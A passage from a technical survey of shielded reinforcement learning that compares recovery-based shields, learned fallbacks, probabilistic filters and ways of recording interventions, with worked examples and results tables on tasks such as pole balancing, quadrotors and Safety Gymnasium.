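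The method is for finite state spaces. Dyna-Q is a version of Q-learning that also learns a model of the environment and trains on simulated experience. When the shield predicts trouble, it copies the part of the Q-table that covers the states within reach. It then runs K rounds of simulated learning on the copy, with the safety check switched on inside the simulation. The agent takes its next action from the updated copy after one more safety check. The original table stays unchanged because an error in the model could otherwise corrupt it permanently.

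In the lorry example, such a shield would find that the straight route ends in a series of refusals. It could then choose the route round the lorry while the car still had room.

The guarantee is worst-case. Jin and colleagues assume that the designer supplies a safe fallback and a model that lists every possible next state, and every executed action passes the check against both. They argue that the copied table converges to the best shielded behaviour, but only if the deployment environment is static, the model is complete and N is large enough to cover every state the agent could reach. They report that in grid worlds even short horizons could be enough to find the best path, and that the method coped with changes between training and deployment without retraining.

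### Training the fallback to reach safety faster

A better fallback can recover from more states, which gives the agent more freedom, as stronger brakes did for the car in the first section. Engineers usually design the fallback by hand, for example as a linear controller that works well only near a resting state. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train the fallback instead.

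Their fallback has two parts. Inside a small base set, a linear controller with a proof keeps the system there. Outside it, a neural network tries to reach the base set as quickly as possible without entering an unsafe state. This network needs no proof, for the same reason that the MPS fallback needs none outside its base set. The proof covers the states from which the combined fallback actually succeeds:

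C = all states from which the fallback stays safe for time T and ends in the base set

A larger T or a faster network makes C larger. A larger T also adds constraints to the calculation at every step, so Yun and colleagues prefer to improve the network.

Their shield adjusts the task policy's proposed action rather than simply accepting or refusing it. It calculates how a small change in the current action would shift the whole simulated recovery, which gives a set of linear constraints on the action. It then executes the permitted action closest to the proposed one. A solution always exists in C, because the fallback's own action satisfies the constraints. In a second phase, the task policy trains with this correction built in.

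The guarantee rules out accidents even in the worst case, but only when the equations of motion are known and deterministic. In practice the program checks the simulated recovery at a finite number of moments, so the proof requires smooth dynamics and a fast enough control rate. Yun and colleagues also prove that an optimal policy from the second phase is the best of all those the trained fallback can certify. A policy that enters states from which this fallback couldn't recover might still be safe and earn more reward.

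They report perfect safety and better performance than every baseline on two tasks: keeping a vehicle in its lane and flying a simulated quadcopter with 10 state variables through a loop. RAMPS handled far larger systems, but without a useful guarantee for long runs.

### Simulating with a model that may be wrong

Every method in this section so far takes the model as given. If the environment is random, the obvious extension is to simulate the recovery many times and accept the action if every simulation succeeds. Showing with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 successful simulations per action.

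*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* avoids the sampling. It learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty is larger where data are scarce. The program passes this uncertainty through each simulated step of the fallback, so the simulation produces a series of ellipsoids instead of a single path. The shield accepts the network's action if all the ellipsoids avoid the unsafe set and the last lies inside the fallback's invariant.

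The guarantee is probabilistic. Each accepted action may carry a small risk, and the risks add up over an episode. The reported limits match a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, which gives 2% over 200 steps. (The paper states 1 in 100,000, but neither its limits nor its figure of 46,000 samples fits that number.)

The calculation is too optimistic, however, because it sets the width of each ellipsoid with a formula for a single variable. For the pole-balancing task, which has four state variables, an ellipsoid of that width misses about 0.8% of a normal distribution instead of 0.01%. When the risk is added up over 200 steps, its limit exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee. Ellipsoids about 30% wider would restore the intended coverage but make the shield more conservative.

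The proof also assumes that the Gaussian processes have well-calibrated uncertainty and that the predicted states are normally distributed. Statistical tests in the appendix rejected normality at every simulated step from 12 to 20 on the obstacle tasks, although the deviations were small.

The experiments compared the method with MPS and DMPS on ten tasks with five runs each. MPS and DMPS used the exact dynamics and ran without noise, so their problem was easier.

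| Task | Learned model | MPS | DMPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| Balancing a pole while moving at a set speed | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 |
| Mountain-car | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 |
| Obstacle on the route | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 |
| Harder obstacle layout | 4.7 | −0.7 | 4.3 |
| Another hard layout | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

None of the three methods had a safety violation at the end of training. The learned model's lead over DMPS on the obstacle tasks is smaller than the variation between runs. The method's protection is weakest early in training, when the network is also least reliable. It broke the safety rules during that period, before the Gaussian processes had enough data.

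The hopping robot shows how much the method depends on its fallback. The robot has 11 state variables, and the region that the linear fallback could keep safe was so small that the shield intervened at every step. The robot earned the full bonus for not falling but never hopped forward. The method also has to start from a fallback with a known invariant, and the designers derived this robot's fallback from the simulator's dynamics. The method doesn't need an exact model at run time, but building the fallback still requires enough knowledge of the system.

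The check is also slow. In a timing test on the pole-balancing task, choosing an action took 6.5 seconds with a lookahead of 100 steps and 116 seconds with 5,000 samples.

### Rules that depend on the past

The methods above keep the system within a set of safe states. Some rules instead concern a sequence of events, like the water tank's rule about switching the valve. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) extends recovery-based shielding to *regular safety properties*, which are rules that a finite automaton can monitor. One example, from the game Seaquest, requires a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and the automaton for this rule has 31 states. As in the water tank example, the method combines the automaton's state with the environment's state.

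RECREG has no hand-written fallback. It trains one alongside the task policy, with the sole aim of making a violation as unlikely as possible. The shield accepts an action if the probability of ever breaking the rule, when the fallback acts from then on, is below a threshold for that step. If the thresholds add up to at most ε, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, and it depends on an accurate estimate of the fallback's risk. RECREG obtains this estimate in three ways:

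| Mode | Source of the risk estimate | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Known transition probabilities | From the first step of training |
| Model-based | Probabilities estimated from counts | After enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | A learned table of risks | Once learning has converged |

The number of visits the theorem requires can be enormous. It grows with (H/ε′)² times the number of states, where H is the number of steps the check looks ahead and ε′ is the permitted error. With 225 states, a lookahead of 10 steps and an error of 0.001, the theorem requires more than 20 billion visits to every state-action pair, before constant factors. The theorem shows that the method works in principle, and the evidence that it works with realistic amounts of data comes from experiments. In most of the small test environments, both modes that Goodall and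 Belardinelli compared with other learning algorithms reached the required safety level. Most of the exceptions were in larger state spaces.

Dividing ε equally among the steps is very cautious. With a limit of 5% over 100 steps, no action may carry a risk above 0.05%. Goodall and Belardinelli describe a less restrictive scheme, which subtracts only each step's immediate risk from the limit and adjusts the remainder to account for having survived that step, much like the drone's risk budget in the previous section.

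They compared the exact mode with ProbShield, an earlier shield that is also given the probabilities. ProbShield's agent declares risk budgets for the next states, as with the interval shield in the previous section.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: return | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1% | −21.4 | 99.0% | −26.0 |
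| Crossing a bridge | 95% | 100% | 1.00 | 97.8% | 0.93 |
| Grid with coloured bombs | 99% | 99.7% | 26.3 | 98.5% | 19.0 |
| Small Pac-Man maze | 99% | 99.7% | 0.995 | 99.3% | 0.966 |

RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield on all four tasks, although its rule excludes some safe policies that ProbShield permits. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference to ProbShield's action space, which grows with the number of actions and next states and makes learning harder. Each method had one result below the required level, but both shortfalls are within the measurement error.

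In Seaquest, where the agent sees only pixels, RECREG estimates the risk by simulating the fallback inside a large learned model of the game. It kept violations low and earned higher returns than the other methods that use the same kind of model. The tabular guarantees apply here only if the learned model is accurate enough, and nobody has proved that it is.

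## How the fallback affects what the network learns

When a shield intervenes during training, it replaces the network's proposed action with another. The learning algorithm has to credit the reward to one of the two actions, and the designer can also subtract a penalty for the correction. These choices affect how quickly the network learns and whether it would still behave safely without the shield. They don't affect safety during training, because the shield blocks the same actions either way.

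### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide shields by what happens to an unsafe action:

- *Replacement* swaps it for an action that doesn't depend on the proposal, such as the fallback's action or a random safe one.
- *Projection* swaps it for the safe action closest to the proposal, as SPICE does.
- *Masking* removes unsafe actions before the network chooses, like the pre-shields for finite models.

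With replacement and projection, the learner can store an intervention in four ways. It can record the proposed action with the reward that followed, the proposed action with a penalty subtracted from that reward, the executed action instead of the proposed one, or both the penalised proposal and the executed action as separate records.

### A two-action example

Suppose a car is so close to a wall that the shield blocks acceleration and brakes instead. The network can only propose accelerating or braking, and it proposes accelerating 80% of the time. A single parameter θ sets this probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so the network proposes accelerating more often when θ is higher.

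*Policy gradient* algorithms, the family that includes PPO, adjust θ after each step:

change in θ = step size × return × slope of log(probability of the recorded action)

At p = 0.8 the slope is 0.2 for accelerating and −0.8 for braking. The figures below leave out the step size.

Suppose braking earns a return of 1. If the learner records its proposals, each proposal to accelerate raises θ by 0.2 and each proposal to brake lowers it by 0.8. The average change is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. This is correct because both proposals end in braking and earn the same return.

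If the learner records the executed action, every step counts as braking and lowers θ by 0.8. The network learns to brake, but only because the return is positive. If the return were −1, the same rule would raise θ by 0.8 per step, and the network would propose accelerating more and more often. The formula assumes that the network chose the recorded actions itself, but here every recorded action is braking, which the network proposes only 20% of the time.

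| What the learner does | Average change in θ if braking earns 1 | Average change in θ if braking costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Records the proposal | 0 | 0 |
| Records the proposal with a penalty of 1 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Records the executed action | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Records both after an intervention | −0.8 | +0.48 |
| Masks accelerating | 0 | 0 |

Only the penalty moves the network towards braking in both cases. Most algorithms also subtract an estimate of the current state's return. This subtraction removes the error in this example, where every step ends the same way, but not in states where the shield accepts some proposals and rejects others.

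With masking, the learner sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, as in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026). If braking is the only safe action and the network gives it 20%, its probability becomes 0.2/0.2 = 1, so there is nothing left to learn in this state. If coasting were also safe, and the network gave it 15% and braking 5%, the mask would change these to 75% and 25%, and the learner would compare only those two actions.

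Q-learning estimates the return after each action, and it can learn from actions that the network didn't choose. Recording the executed action therefore doesn't bias the estimate for braking. But the estimate for accelerating stays at its initial value, because the car never accelerates here. If that value is too high, the network keeps proposing to accelerate. The error also spreads to earlier states, because Q-learning values each state by the highest estimate among its actions.

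This helps explain why published advice differs. The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends tying the reward to the executed action. Krasowski and colleagues recommend this only for algorithms that can learn from other controllers' actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) found that projection generally disrupts Q-learning, although a simple alternative solves the problem. They also found that policy gradient methods need a correction to stay unbiased.

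### Many proposals, one executed action

Projection has a further problem when actions are continuous. The car in the first section, 10 m from the wall at 7 m/s with reliable brakes, may accelerate at up to about 1.8 m/s². Projection turns proposals of 2, 3 and 4 m/s² into the same 1.8, so they all earn the same reward and the learner can't tell that 2 was nearly acceptable and 4 was far off. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

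A designer can train with projection in two ways. The first treats the shield as part of the environment, so the learning algorithm stays unchanged and has to learn the shield's effect from rewards. The second treats the shield as the last layer of the network and calculates how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action. In this second design, aliasing, where different proposals lead to the same executed action, removes the learning signal directly. For example, changing a proposal from 3 to 2.9 leaves the executed action at 1.8, so the calculated slope is zero. If an action has several components, the signal disappears only in the direction that crosses the boundary of the safe set.

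Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable return is the same whether or not the shield is part of the network. In their experiments, aliasing did more damage when the shield was part of the network, but with suitable corrections that design could match or beat the other.

A common correction is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions. This penalty would be 0.2 for a proposal of 2 and 2.2 for a proposal of 4, which restores a slope towards the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which such penalties often did better than constant penalties or no penalty.

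### A controlled comparison

Krasowski and colleagues tested the three kinds of shield on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and making a quadrotor hover at a fixed point despite small random disturbances. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane. All the shields used the same proved invariant, so differences in permissiveness came only from how each shield handled actions. The researchers combined each shield with five learners (TD3, SAC, DQN, and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions) and ran each combination ten times. Each run lasted 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

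No shielded learner broke the safety rule, but the unshielded ones did, even after their performance had levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one earned more reward than projection or masking, averaged over the five learners. Replacement also intervened much less often than projection.

The best way to record an intervention depended on the kind of shield:

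| Record | With replacement | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Worked well | Much worse than with replacement |
| Proposal with a penalty | Best | Best |
| Executed action, or both | Worse than the proposal alone | Better than the proposal alone |

With the penalty, the shielded learners did better than the average unshielded learner, and a constant penalty was enough. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that recording the executed action hurt the replacement method because a random safe action can be very different from anything the network would have chosen. The harm was clearest with PPO, as we would expect from the two-action example.

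Whichever action is recorded, projection always leaves the system at the edge of what is safe, so the next step may offer few safe actions. Several unsafe proposals in a row make this worse. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the optimization problem without a solution.

The result for masking applies mainly to continuous actions. Krasowski and colleagues had to invent a masking method for these, and it works only when the safe actions form a box centred on the middle of the full range. For discrete actions, masking was easy to implement and did well.

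Both tasks reward the system for staying near a resting point, so the ranking may not hold for other tasks. Krasowski and colleagues cite a driving study in which masking learned slightly faster than projection. Penalties for corrections don't always help. In the 15×9 grid of Alshiekh and colleagues, the only shielded learner that found the best path received no penalty.

### Enforcing rules after, during or inside training

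Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl (2026), in *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL*, asked a related question about rules that state when an action makes sense. For instance, a robot should close its gripper only when the gripper is open and in position around a block. These are task rules rather than safety proofs, but a program can enforce them the way a shield does.

Three systems used the same hand-written rules. The first applied them only after training, the second during and after training, and the third trained part of its network to imitate them and then ran without an outside check. The tasks were a maze with locked doors and hidden keys, a robot arm that lifts a block, and a taxi that collects and delivers passengers on a map of Astoria, New York.

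| Where the rules act | Maze, success rate | Robot arm, steps to reach 97% success | Taxi, success on new journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 88.8% | About 250,000 | – |
| After training only | 90.0% | About 250,000 | 70.8% |
| During and after training | 98.2% | About 100,000 | 68.4% |
| Inside the network | 93.8% | About 100,000 | 64.0% |

Adding the rules after training made little difference in the maze, since the 1.2-point gain is much smaller than the variation between runs. Enforcing them during training helped on two of the three tasks. Unlike a shield, however, this program also performs the action as soon as its conditions hold, so the network only has to reach the right place. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the program doing part of the task. The network that learned the rules sometimes did nearly as well, but it only approximates them, so it can break them. On the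 taxi task, it had the lowest success rate despite six times as much training.

### Does a shield lower the best possible return?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, a 2026 conference paper by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, disputes many researchers' assumption that hard safety constraints during training reduce the return a network can eventually reach. The paper uses the term *safety filter* for a shield that works directly on the original environment rather than on a finite abstraction of it.

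Let Ω* be the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that some controller can keep the system inside forever. Let A_safe(s) be the set of actions in state s after which every possible next state is in Ω*. A filter F takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action to execute. It is *perfect* if, for every state s in Ω*:

1. F(s, a) is in A_safe(s), whatever the proposal a.
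2. F(s, a) = a whenever a is in A_safe(s).

The first condition makes the filter safe. The second makes it as permissive as possible, because it never changes a safe action.

The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment and the filter don't change over time. It has three parts:

- **Safety.** The system stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
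- **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks with bounded, discounted rewards also converges with the filter in place.
- **Optimality.** If a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, then that policy, executed through the same filter, is safe and comes within ε of the best return of any policy that is always safe.

The proof, in the extended version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), compares two equations for the best achievable value V. Without a filter, but with only safe actions allowed, the equation is:

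V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)]

With the filter, the learner may propose any action a, but it gets the reward and next state of F(s, a). Because the filter is perfect, F(s, a) takes every value in A_safe(s) and no others. Maximizing over proposed actions is therefore the same as maximizing over A_safe(s), so the two Bellman equations are identical. They have only one solution, so the optimal values are equal.

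This doesn't contradict REVEL's regret bound, which gets worse as interventions become more frequent. The bound only limits how bad the result can be, so it doesn't prove that interventions cause a loss.

The theorem's benchmark is the best policy that is always safe. A policy that is allowed to take risks can earn more, for instance by taking the risky shortcut in the first section, which a perfect filter would block. Any method that enforces the safety rule gives up this extra reward.

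### Lower ceilings and slower learning

Most of the shields in earlier sections are not perfect in this sense. If a shield blocks some safe actions, F(s, a) covers only part of A_safe(s), so the maximum is over a smaller set. The best return falls if the best safe policy needs one of the blocked actions, and otherwise stays the same.

In the example of the cart on the ridge, a network behind a perfect filter could hold the cart as far out as 3.25 m, one gust short of the edge of the largest possible invariant. However long the network trains, the limit is 1.75 m with the original fallback and 2.95 m after REVEL's first update. The theorem shows what REVEL gains by enlarging the invariant, though it doesn't cover REVEL's training as a whole, because the filter changes.

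A worst-case model that includes next states that cannot occur has the same effect as a poor fallback. Wide bands in a finite model, such as the water tank's one-litre steps, also have this effect.

A network can also fall short of the best possible return when the shield doesn't lower that return. Model predictive shielding and its dynamic version, DMPS, accept the same proposals in every state, so the best possible return is the same under both. The large gap between them on the hardest gate task therefore came from learning, since the network under the plain version didn't learn to get through in the available training time.

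A designer needs to know which of these problems is limiting performance. More training, a penalty or a better replacement action can help when the network learns slowly, but raising the maximum achievable performance requires a better fallback, a larger invariant or a more accurate model.

Shields can also speed up learning, as the finite-state shields often did. The convergence part of the theorem doesn't show which effect is larger, because it gives no convergence rate. It also requires the algorithm's usual conditions to hold with the filter in place, including enough exploration of the actions it allows.

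### Experiments with learned filters

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated safety problems. In one, a car must reach a goal while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the other, it earns reward for driving fast around a circle inside a wall.

This car's sensors supply 40 or more readings, too many for anyone to compute a perfect filter. Oh and colleagues estimate that the exact method fails beyond six continuous state variables, so they trained a fallback by reinforcement learning and built two filters around it. The first uses a neural network to estimate whether the situation is safe, and has no guarantee. The second uses model predictive shielding, which simulates the fallback for up to 100 steps and counts a stopped car as the safe end state. Its guarantee depends on the simulation being accurate.

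The experiments compared SAC trained behind each filter with unfiltered SAC, whose episodes ended after a violation, and with CPO. Each method had five runs, with 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task.

| | Violations in training | Return on the goal task | Return on the circle task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with simulation filter | None | Similar to SAC | Highest, and reached soonest |
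| SAC with estimated filter | Fewer than SAC or CPO | Similar to SAC | Similar to SAC |
| SAC without a filter | Many | – | – |
| CPO | Many | Much lower, similar after longer training | Very low, similar to SAC after longer training |

The filter helped more on the circle task, where going faster takes the car closer to the wall. On the goal task, the shortest route often avoids every obstacle, so there was less unsafe exploration to prevent.

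These results show that an imperfect filter need not reduce return on tasks like these. They don't test the theorem, because neither filter is perfect and the best safe return is unknown. The faster learning on the circle task doesn't account for training the filter's fallback, which took 2 million simulated steps, 20 times as many as the task policy used on the goal task. That training could still be worthwhile if many tasks share one filter, as Oh and colleagues propose.

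### Taking the shield away

The optimality result covers the network and its filter together, so it does not guarantee that the network is safe alone. Oh and colleagues' recipe keeps the filter attached in deployment. In the filtered environment, a refused proposal has the same value as the action that replaces it. A network that always proposes driving into the wall can therefore be optimal, as long as the filter replaces every such proposal with the best safe action. Markgraf and colleagues say that treating a shield as part of the environment produces an unsafe policy acting in a safeguarded world.

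Experiments that remove the shield confirm the risk. Many of the spacecraft-docking agents in the first section failed without it, and Hamilton and colleagues found that the random seed determined which agents came to depend on the shield. The two-action example suggests one reason. If proposing to accelerate and proposing to brake have the same result, the average update is zero, so the network's preference depends on its starting weights and on chance.

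A penalty for interventions makes proposing a refused action worse than proposing the fallback's action directly. Under the switching rule, the monitor would accept the fallback's action if the network proposed it, so the network can avoid the penalty without losing any reward. The best policy under a penalty therefore never proposes a refused action in the states it visits, and its return is as high as it would be without the penalty.

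Real training only approaches this result. The network may still propose dangerous actions in states it rarely visited. A policy that chooses partly at random will also receive penalties near the boundary, and may learn to stay further from it than necessary.

A designer can estimate how much a network depends on its shield without switching the shield off. If the shield never intervenes in an episode, the episode would have gone the same way without it. The share of episodes with at least one intervention is therefore an upper limit on the share that would become unsafe without the shield. The two shares can be close, as in Zhu and colleagues' pendulum benchmark, where the shield intervened only slightly more often than the network failed without it.

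Krasowski and colleagues counted interventions in 30 test episodes on their pendulum, comparing four ways of recording interventions in the training data. For PPO with discrete actions and a projecting shield, the network trained on executed actions needed correction at 28% of steps, compared with 0 to 3% for the other three.

Thirty episodes without an intervention are weak evidence of safety, however. A network that needs the shield in 9% of episodes has about a 6% chance of completing 30 episodes without it. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 episodes without an intervention, and the result holds only for the conditions tested.
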